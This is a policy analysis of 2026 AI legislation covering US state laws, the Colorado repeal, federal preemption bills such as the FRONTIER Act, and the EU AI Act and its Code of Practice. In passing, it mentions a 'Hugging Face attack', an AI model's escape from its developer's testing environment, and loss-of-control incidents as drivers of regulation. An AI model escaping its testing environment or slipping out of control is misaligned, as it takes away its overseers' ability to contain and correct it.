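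The money at stake is up to $21 billion left over after states planned their networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, missed its March deadline for the notice on AI laws. Its head told Congress in June that she had made "no final decision". By late September the agency had issued neither the notice nor its general guidance on how states could spend the leftover money. The delay held up funds for every state, including those with no AI laws, and two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, joined Democrats in asking for the guidance (Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026)).

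The same programme shows that a legally doubtful condition can still work. NTIA had told states that it would withhold money over their net neutrality and affordable-broadband laws. Legal analysts questioned this position in Community Networks' *Experts*. California had until 1 November 2026 to accept $1.42 billion in broadband grants. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, warned that accepting would prevent the state from enforcing its internet rules for 14 years. California took the money anyway, but disputed the conditions and said it still wanted to enforce those rules (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

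The grant conditions in that dispute did not concern AI, but Trump's order asks agencies to consider the same kind of bargain, in which a state promises not to enforce its AI laws while it receives a grant. A governor who signs gives up enforcement without a vote in the legislature. Advocates who win a state law should therefore keep track of what the state's grant offices agree to.

Direct political pressure may also have worked in Republican states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans. The bill did not pass. But the order seems to have discouraged little legislation in most states. The Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

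### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law was the broadest any state had passed. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024. It covered AI that helped decide who got a job, a home, a loan or a school place. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and disclose how they had trained their systems. Businesses that used the systems had to assess their effects and tell the people concerned. It was not a frontier safety law, and it bound many more companies than SB 53 does, including ordinary employers and lenders. Its requirements were due to take effect in February 2026.

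Opposition to the Colorado act began within the state's own government. When Polis signed it, he attached a statement of "reservations" about innovation and competition. Five other leading Colorado Democrats shared his concerns, according to KUNC (2026), including Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have had to enforce the act. The legislature tried and failed to amend it in spring 2025, then voted in August to postpone it to 30 June 2026. The delay came after the Senate had rejected the federal moratorium and almost four months before Trump's order, so federal pressure probably had little to do with it.

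The cause of the final repeal is less clear. A working group that Polis had convened proposed a narrower replacement in March 2026, several weeks before xAI sued. When the Justice Department joined the case, Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction. The joint motion to pause the case cited the chance that legislators would replace the law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 189, on 1 May, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May (Proskauer). Polis signed it on 14 May.

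Federal action probably made a likely repeal more certain and perhaps somewhat faster, but industry pressure mattered more. Although legislators who had failed to agree in 2025 agreed in nine days once the federal government was in court, they also had a deadline of 30 June for every other company and a replacement text that they had lacked a year earlier. Companies had been making the case against the act since 2024 and had persuaded the governor and the attorney general of much of it. xAI quoted the Colorado Democrats' own criticisms in its complaint.

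SB 189 replaced the duty of care with notices, record-keeping and rights for people affected by automated decisions. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticised the repeal of significant parts of the 2024 act. The new law still has some strong provisions, such as one that voids contract clauses letting a company pass on the cost of its own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

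Seven weeks after Governor Polis signed the repeal of Colorado's AI law, the FTC published its proposal on state AI laws and used the repealed law as its example (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Who ended which laws

Washington has not ended any state AI law by its own action. SB 53, California's training-data law, Minnesota's ban and New York City's hiring law all remained in force in December 2026, and Illinois passed its audit requirement five months after Trump's order. Federal courts ended California's election deepfake rules, but in suits brought by private parties. State legislatures did more to undo these laws. Colorado's legislature replaced its act before it took effect, and New York's rewrote the RAISE Act about three months after Governor Hochul signed it.

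This record covers only one year, and the appeals in California and Minnesota could change it. A president can revoke the order at any time. Another moratorium with no federal duties attached looks unlikely to pass in the next two years, because Democrats take control of the House in January. For now, an advocate estimating how long a state law will last should probably give more weight to the state's governor and attorney general than to the president.

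The start date also matters. Colorado's act was law for three days short of two years and never bound anyone. Its first duties were originally due to start more than twenty months after signing, and in that time companies could argue against costs they had not yet paid while nobody could point to any benefit. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, so companies had published their first frameworks before its opponents could organise a delay. In Illinois, audits start almost eighteen months after Pritzker signed SB 315. They are the part of the state frontier laws most at risk of never taking effect, as happened in Colorado, although Pritzker, unlike Polis, wanted the law he signed.

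## Congress in 2026: federal safety rules in exchange for state powers

The 2025 moratorium would have taken powers from the states without adding any federal safety rules in return. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have done both. It would have placed binding safety duties on frontier developers and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. They introduced a narrower bill in July, and Trahan has since revised it so that stricter state laws would stand. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

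### The June draft

According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back an AI bill that preempted state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an AI model with groundbreaking hacking abilities, moved her to support one. In a joint Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that AI risks cross state lines and that a national framework must outlast changes of Congress and president, which they thought only a law written by both parties could do. Two more members from each party joined them.

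Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was 269 pages long and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. Its safety rules closely followed the three state laws. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious incident, as in California, and 24 hours if it put lives at imminent risk.

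The main addition was a new kind of auditor, the "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal license. Each large developer would have had to bring one in twice a year. Illinois's auditors check whether a company obeys the law and follows its own framework. The licensed verifiers would also have judged whether the company's precautions were good enough. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, would have issued the licenses. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the center for three years, but Congress would have had to provide the money in separate bills.

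In exchange, the draft barred states from establishing, keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. States could still apply their general laws and regulate models after deployment, including how companies sell them and how people use them. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that many state laws don't clearly separate development from deployment. A state could probably have kept a rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but it might have lost one that forced the company to train the chatbot differently.

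Trahan's office published a document that listed California's training-data law, and part of the state's law on marking AI-generated content, as preempted. It described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" instead, a distinction the draft itself did not make.

The bar on state laws and the federal center's authority would both have expired after three years. If Congress did nothing in that time, states would have regained their powers just as the center lost the power to license verifiers, so both sides would have had a reason to negotiate again. The chemicals law of 2016 was less balanced, because preemption continued after the EPA's fees expired.

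The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described opposition among progressives in Trahan's state. More than 200 state legislators from both parties had also asked Congress to drop the preemption clause.

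### The July bill

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept the safety rules and dropped the chapters on jobs and cybersecurity. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides companies into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents. Companies that had also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI would have to publish a framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly outside audit. The spending test would cover a laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but modest sales, which SB 53 exempts from its main duties.

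The audit clause is almost the same as the one in Illinois's law. New York's legislators had deleted such a clause in June 2025, and it reached Congress by way of Illinois thirteen months later.

Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to assess them at least every six months. The June draft required this of every developer with more than $500 million in revenue, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained of an "aggressive auditing regime".

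The bill treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very dangerous model could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the nonprofit that had criticised SB 53 as too weak to be a national standard, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that developers would make this judgment themselves. That is mostly right. A verifier would give an independent opinion, but the company would only have to answer the verifier's recommendations in writing within 14 days, not adopt them.

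Verifiers would also have limited reason to be strict. People injured by a model could sue its verifier only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that approved unsafe models could lose its license, so the system would depend heavily on how willing the federal office was to revoke licenses.

Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York and Illinois, instead of the 15 days in the June draft. Loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which California officials decided SB 53 did not cover. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute what it means.

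A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for frameworks, license the verifiers and receive the reports. But the July bill leaves out the $100 million a year, and its only new money for the office comes from fees to run the company register. The Under Secretary could exempt companies by raising the thresholds for coverage, but could not lower the thresholds to cover more companies.

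The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if a company uses the model only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the risk remained. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so deliberately could face ten years in prison.

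No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. This addresses a complaint by the Institute for Law & AI that the government had used legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. The clause would protect companies from improvised orders but also limit a president who wanted to act before a danger became imminent.

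### The July preemption clause

Under the FRONTIER Act, no state or city could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what they disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and incident reports to governments. States would keep their general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, child-safety laws and control over their own purchases. The ban would probably not have stopped California's November suit against OpenAI, which relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

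The July clause covers fewer subjects than the June one, but it has no end date and would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill.

Courts would probably have to decide what "new" means. It could refer to duties that federal law doesn't already impose, or to duties that a state adds after the federal law passes. SB 53 would survive under the second reading. Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But judges start from the text of a law, and if they found the wording clear, they would give little weight to a summary by one sponsor's office.

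The part on incident reports is headed "Frontier AI incident reporting", but it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not require any link to a catastrophe. It might therefore displace a state rule requiring the developer of a medical AI model to report errors that injured patients. ARI warned that the clause could affect laws protecting patients and consumers, and the text supports that warning.

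On a plain reading, the clause also leaves out a measure that advocates might value, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models like the one in the first RAISE Act. Such a ban is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report, so states could still pass one, although companies would argue that it conflicted with the federal system. The July bill would therefore displace the modest duties that states have enacted and leave room for a much tougher one that governors have so far vetoed or bargained away.

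### Trahan's update

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an essay of 1 December, Trahan (2026) describes how she is updating the bill. Independent evaluators would have embedded access to the largest developers, and companies would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. If a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately, the government could order it to take specific corrective action or pause its models. The July bill allows an emergency order only when a catastrophe is imminent, so the update would let the government act much earlier. It would also let the government enforce the kind of recommendations that companies could ignore under the July bill.

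Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill does not preempt stronger state laws. The federal rules would therefore be a minimum that states could exceed.

| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier twice a year for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifier at least twice a year for the very largest | Evaluators with embedded access to the largest developers |
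| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Near misses as well as incidents |
| Federal office | Existing testing center, with powers that expire after three years | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Power over a dangerous model | Court injunctions and fines | Emergency orders if catastrophe is imminent | Corrective orders or a pause if precautions are inadequate |
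| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, permanently | None that are stricter |

Trahan credits Obernolte as co-author of the July bill but describes the update as her own work. It is uncertain whether he or any other Republican still supports it.

### What would be left of the Illinois law

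Illinois's SB 315 is a good test of the three versions because it contains the most duties of the three state laws.

| Part of SB 315 | June draft | July bill | Trahan's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Suspended for three years | Displaced | Stands |
| Yearly outside audit | Suspended for three years | Displaced | Stands |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Probably suspended | Displaced | Stands |
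| Whistleblower protection | Probably suspended, with a narrower federal version in its place | Probably stands | Stands |
| Yearly company filings | Probably suspended | Unclear | Stands |

This assumes that courts would read "new" as Trahan's office does. The entry for filings is unclear because the July clause mentions state registration requirements only in connection with reducing catastrophic risk, and a list of a company's owners has little to do with that. The July bill has no whistleblower protection of its own, so the protection in SB 315 would matter more under it than under the June draft.

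When a federal bill's provisions take effect matters as much as which subjects they cover. If the president had signed the July bill on 1 July 2027, Illinois would have lost its incident reporting that day, but the federal office would have had until 28 December to open a channel for reports. Illinois's framework and audit requirements, due in January 2028, would never have taken effect, and the federal ones would have been due by 1 July 2028, six months later. California's duty to publish a framework, which is already in force, would have lapsed for a year. Of the main federal duties, only two would have started immediately: publishing transparency reports on new models, and telling law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that put lives at imminent risk.

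Licensed verifiers would have taken longer. The largest developers would have had a year to hire one from the day the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with room for a new client, so a license issued in mid-2028 would have meant a deadline in mid-2029. Federal offices also often miss their own deadlines, as USDA did with its food labels. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing, supported the July bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, roughly as under the 2016 chemicals law.

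Under the July bill, Illinois's attorney general, like any other state's, could still opt in to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and could sue a developer for up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The state would have to give way if the US attorney general sued over the same violation. Even so, a state with no frontier law of its own, such as Ohio, would gain a new power, and other states could enforce the federal rules if the federal government chose not to.

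### Whether to accept the trade

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, was the strongest defender of the June draft among people who want AI safety rules. His July 2026 essay *The Flood* described the draft as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, with better enforcement and more money for the federal testing center. He accepted that state laws were strong and that better deals might come, but thought the draft's safety gains were real. When the July bill appeared, he argued that federal evaluation by outside organisations would quickly build capacity beyond improvised decisions by the executive branch.

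The best argument for the trade is that it could give the federal government staff who can judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. California's enforcement of SB 53, however good, does not provide that staff, and some of those judgments require secrets that only the federal government holds. But the argument depends on funding. The June draft authorized $300 million over three years, while the July bill created a more powerful office without authorizing a budget for it.

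Companies and many conservatives, along with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, want uniform federal law for a different reason, usually the cost of different state rules. Obernolte's office cited a patchwork of state rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Concern about differing rules is weak for frontier safety because the three state laws are so alike. The argument about capacity would apply even if all fifty states passed identical laws.

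ARI rejected the June draft. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said states had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled on technology rules. The group had begun advertising against Trahan in Massachusetts days before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

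Leicht thinks two tactical decisions explain the opposition. Safety groups believed waiting would help them, because state laws and public concern would keep improving the terms they could get. They had also defeated the moratorium as part of a broad alliance that included child-safety groups, labor unions and right-wing populists. Most of those allies would not have given up state powers for rules on catastrophic risk alone, so a safety group that accepted the trade would have risked losing them.

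He considers both decisions reasonable but damaging. In his view the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to school shootings, and one ended with images of a vigil for dead children. A politician who cared about frontier safety and was willing to make concessions elsewhere would learn to expect attacks. Leicht has taken a side in the dispute, since he says he liked the draft, but the danger he describes is real. Obernolte needed months to find a single Democratic partner, and the groups that cared most about her issue then campaigned against her.

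A third group wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than accept or defeat it. This was the position of the Institute for Law & AI, since rejecting the draft would leave the executive branch's improvised powers in place. When the July bill appeared, Charlie Bullock, a researcher there, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office, also quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. He thought the bill was meaningfully better than the June draft but saw important issues still to settle.

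### Whether waiting paid off

The terms improved, as ARI's side had expected. In seven weeks the sponsors narrowed preemption, cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and added emergency orders. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft over preemption, backed the July bill, according to Trahan's office in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. By December the revised bill also preserved stronger state laws.

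But some of the July changes did not favor the people who had held out. The sponsors dropped the three-year limit on preemption and the protection for whistleblowers, and restricted the licensed verifiers to the largest companies. A state that valued its power to make new rules in the 2030s was arguably better off with the June draft.

It is also hard to tell who deserves credit for the improvements. Opposition made preemption a political liability for the sponsors, while groups such as AVERI and the Institute for Law & AI gave them detailed advice on what to change. The sponsors had presented the June text as a draft for comment, so they would probably have changed something even without an advertising campaign. The Hugging Face attack explains little of the July revision because it came too late to have shaped most of a 74-page bill. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited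 a model's escape from its developer's testing environment "just this week".

The November election better explains the later move to a floor. Trahan writes that the July bill's requirements "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress" and are now "table stakes". She also credits months of feedback and the growing risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. By then, the Hugging Face attack had also had four months to influence opinion. ARI's prediction came true, but largely because of an election result and an accident that its supporters could not have counted on in June.

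Better terms in a bill also have no effect until a version passes. Leicht himself thought the June draft was never likely to become law, so opposing it probably did little harm in the short run. The invented figures used earlier to compare state and federal laws show roughly when holding out for better terms makes sense. In that example, a federal ceiling brought a net gain of 4.9 years of fully enforced duty, after subtracting the state law it replaced, and a floor would bring 6.4. Holding out for the floor makes sense only if its chance of enactment is at least 77 percent of the ceiling's. If the ceiling had a 15 percent chance, the floor would need about 11.5 percent. Any delay would raise the chance the floor needs, especially for people who expect dangerous systems soon.

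### Rival bills

Two proposals from early December would go further than the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.

Hashim and colleagues call these the strongest and most comprehensive bills so far. Like Trahan's update, they would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and neither would preempt stronger state laws. Maloy's backing shows that at least one Republican will support a frontier safety bill that leaves those laws in place.

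On the left, Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting the Ban Superintelligence Act. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on advanced AI and have full access to developers' systems and data centers, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Moderate Democrats have not said whether they would support the bill.

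One major developer now wants more than the July bill would have required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes compulsory risk assessments, evaluators stationed inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Trahan's update includes similar evaluators and a power to pause models. Developer support helped in Illinois, where Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the lobbying against SB 315.

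### The midterms, the money and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. From January they will control the committees and will be able to hold hearings, compel executives to testify and decide which bills advance. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan plans one bill requiring independent experts to test leading models and another clarifying that companies can be liable when AI systems cause harm.

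Trahan reads the election as a mandate for AI rules. She cites exit polls, in which voters named AI as a major factor, and the local votes on data centers. That reading is convenient for her, and the local votes were mostly about water, electricity and land.

The results of campaign spending don't clearly support it either. The most expensive test was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for the House. Public First, a campaign network linked to ARI, spent heavily to elect him, and Leading the Future, which is backed by technology investors, spent heavily to defeat him. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favorite from the start. One race isn't enough to tell whether the money was wasted, since it raised Bores's profile and drew national attention to the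 companies' spending.

Leicht worries more about the effect on other politicians. Because each network tries to defeat the candidates the other supports, a member of Congress who takes a position on AI may face a well-funded opponent. He reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on AI. More money is coming, because employees of the leading developers will become rich as their companies go public. He urges these employees to fund many separate groups across both parties, since a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate has to make sense to conservatives too. The objection he takes most seriously is that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and cannot win without labor and child-safety groups, so a single broad coalition is the realistic choice.

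Even after the election, Democrats will need some Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump can then veto the bill, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

Trump's administration has acted in ways that make the veto somewhat less certain. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing plan would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Trump may accept rules that leave the decisions with his own officials. He may equally prefer to keep a power that no statute limits, which the July bill would have taken from him.

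The election has therefore changed which bills Congress will consider more than it has changed the odds of passing one. The risk that Congress will displace state frontier laws without replacing them has fallen sharply. A bill with a federal floor now has a sponsor in the majority, but Republicans will probably want something in return for the votes it needs, and Obernolte wanted preemption from the start. If a bargain passes in 2027 or 2028, its terms could be closer to those of July 2026 than to those of December. A delayed start and an expiry date for preemption would then be easier to win than no preemption at all.

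H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. Like every other unpassed bill, it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year. Republican leaders tried this with preemption in the 2025 defense bill and failed, even though their party controlled both chambers and the White House.

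## The European Union: one AI law for 27 countries

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts binding safety duties on developers of the most powerful models and largely bars the 27 member states from adding their own. The EU adopted it before any member state had a law on frontier models. In the United States, Congress is still debating whether a national AI law should leave room for stricter state laws.

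### How an EU law is made

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts the bills, and in nearly every field only it can formally propose them. Advocates therefore have good reason to start while officials are still deciding what a bill will cover. The draft then goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments vote. Parliament assigns each bill to a rapporteur, a member who prepares Parliament's position and negotiates for it.

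Most laws pass the Council if at least 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population support them. Blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population. Parliament and the Council usually settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues. Small groups have difficulty influencing these meetings because the working drafts are rarely public.

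After a law passes, the Commission publishes guidelines, standards bodies write technical norms, and experts may draft codes of practice. The Commission encourages citizen groups to join its early consultations and pays for some of their work. In 2017, EU grants made up about half the budget of BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Companies tend to do better later, when the work becomes technical and a small group may have used up its staff time.

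### The national route and the Brussels route

A group can take the national route, persuading its own government to press its case in the Council, or the Brussels route, lobbying the Commission and Parliament directly. Spohr, Bernhagen and Krüger (2025), in *Subnational Lobbying on National Policymaking*, take this distinction from the political scientist Justin Greenwood. They also cite Jan Beyers and Bart Kerremans, who found that groups with weak connections at home seek attention at the European level.

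Bypassing a national government to lobby the EU doesn't always help. Callanan studied how local governments in Denmark, Ireland and Britain lobbied on EU environmental laws, and found that interests with little influence at home may have little in Brussels too. Dür and Mateo (2014) argue that business groups are more active at EU level than other groups, and that the size of the difference depends on a group's resources. This resembles Miller's evidence that few American citizen groups lobby in more than one state.

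A bill's subject may matter more than the kind of group lobbying on it. *Multilevel venue-shopping in Europe* (Beyers 2009) compared groups in France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. French groups had extensive European contacts and Dutch groups comparatively few, but the policy issue explained much more than a group's political capabilities. Rozbicka, Fink-Hafner and colleagues used data on almost 2,900 national groups and 20 EU proposals, and they also considered a group's allies and the arguments around a proposal as well as the group's own characteristics.

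Groups also lobby more than one level of government. Spohr and colleagues studied lobbying on 23 German federal laws and found that groups approached regional governments as well as the federal government. They did so when a regional government shared their position, not because the federal government had shut them out. On the AI Act, the safety groups had few allies among national governments and relied mainly on lobbying in Brussels. Two European AI companies had the support of national governments and nearly defeated the safety groups.

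### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. For example, it classed software that ranked job applicants as high-risk and set strict requirements for its maker. A model that could rank applicants, write code and answer chemistry questions had no specific intended use, so it fell largely outside the draft.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, objected to this gap in its response to the Commission's consultation that August. It argued that the law should cover general-purpose systems themselves, because otherwise responsibility would fall on the smaller companies that built products with them. The Future Society, another nonprofit with staff in Brussels, also worked on the issue for years. Large American developers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the main duties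 to fall on companies that used the technology for high-risk purposes.

The Council's first text on general-purpose systems, in late 2021, would have left them mostly exempt. Its formal position, in December 2022, covered them but postponed the details. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which made the case for covering them much easier to explain to legislators. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and more than fifty experts published a statement opposing any exemption. In June Parliament voted 499–28 for a text that set requirements for every "foundation model", including reducing foreseeable risks and testing with the help of independent experts. The release of ChatGPT probably contributed more to that majority than any advocate did, but advocates had raised the issue more than a year earlier.

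In November 2023, when a final deal was close, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. The French developer Mistral, which had a former French digital minister as an adviser, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had argued that strict rules would hurt Europe's own companies. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio publicly urged the governments to keep the rules.

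The three countries have about 47 percent of the EU's population, over the 35 percent needed to block a law, but blocking also takes a fourth government. They had influence even without a formal block, since no Council presidency wants to override the Council's largest members. On 8 December 2023, after more than 35 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on rules with two tiers.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate smaller models as having systemic risk.

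The advocates won binding duties that three large governments had tried to remove, but they lost Parliament's broader version, in which the duty to reduce risks covered all foundation models. CSIS notes that the Act also does not require outside evaluation. The Act generally exempts research and testing that a company does before it releases a model, an exemption that became important in 2026.

### The Code of Practice

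The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the model rules, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the process. Bengio led the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of California's expert report, helped lead the work on transparency. Marietje Schaake, a former member of Parliament, led the group on companies' internal governance.

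The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Civil society groups criticised the separate workshops that developers had with the drafters, and Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began. The table compares some of the Act's duties for systemic-risk models with the Code's version.

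| Duty in the Act | What the Code adds |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | A written safety framework, with limits set in advance; it must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Evaluate the model | Independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators |
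| Report serious incidents without undue delay | A first report within 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Keep documentation for the AI Office | A report on the model's risks, due by its release |

The Code therefore restored part of the outside evaluation that advocates had lost in the Act, though with two exceptions that a company could try to interpret broadly. The Code's duties overlap with those of SB 53, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Under the Code, the AI Office gets the full documents, and the public gets a summary only where that helps reduce the risks.

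Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### Why member states cannot go further

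The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without national legislation. It rests mainly on Article 114 of one of the EU's founding treaties, which lets the EU replace differing national rules to keep a single market. The Act's preamble states that countries may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Act therefore works mostly like a US federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules.

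The Act still lets countries protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, set stricter limits on facial recognition by police, and make their own rules on national security. Countries also keep their own criminal law. Italy's national AI law, passed in September 2025, made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. None of these exceptions lets a country require more of a frontier developer than the Act does, and only the Commission can enforce the rules on models.

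Article 114 also has a provision similar to California's waiver. A country can ask the Commission to approve a stricter rule that protects the environment or the working environment if the country has new scientific evidence and a problem specific to its territory. If the Commission does not decide within six months, the rule is approved automatically. A national rule on catastrophic AI risk would almost certainly fail the requirement that the problem be specific to one country, because a risk such as an engineered pathogen threatens every country.

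The treaty gives slightly more protection to strict national laws that already exist, but in 2021 no member state had a frontier AI law to protect. In the United States, California's exhaust rules and the chemical laws of more than thirty states had given their defenders bargaining power. The EU's preemption of national rules on AI models took no existing law away from any government, so it attracted little of the opposition that the FRONTIER Act faced.

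An advocate who loses in Brussels therefore cannot seek a stricter model law in Paris or Dublin, and cannot get a new bill in Brussels unless the Commission proposes one. But no government above the EU can cancel what it decides. The closest equivalent is foreign pressure. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price".

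### What the omnibus delayed

Companies and governments that disliked the Act could still try to change it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus on AI, as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote for the agreed text on 16 June. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and it became law in late July, days before the AI Act's main high-risk requirements would have started.

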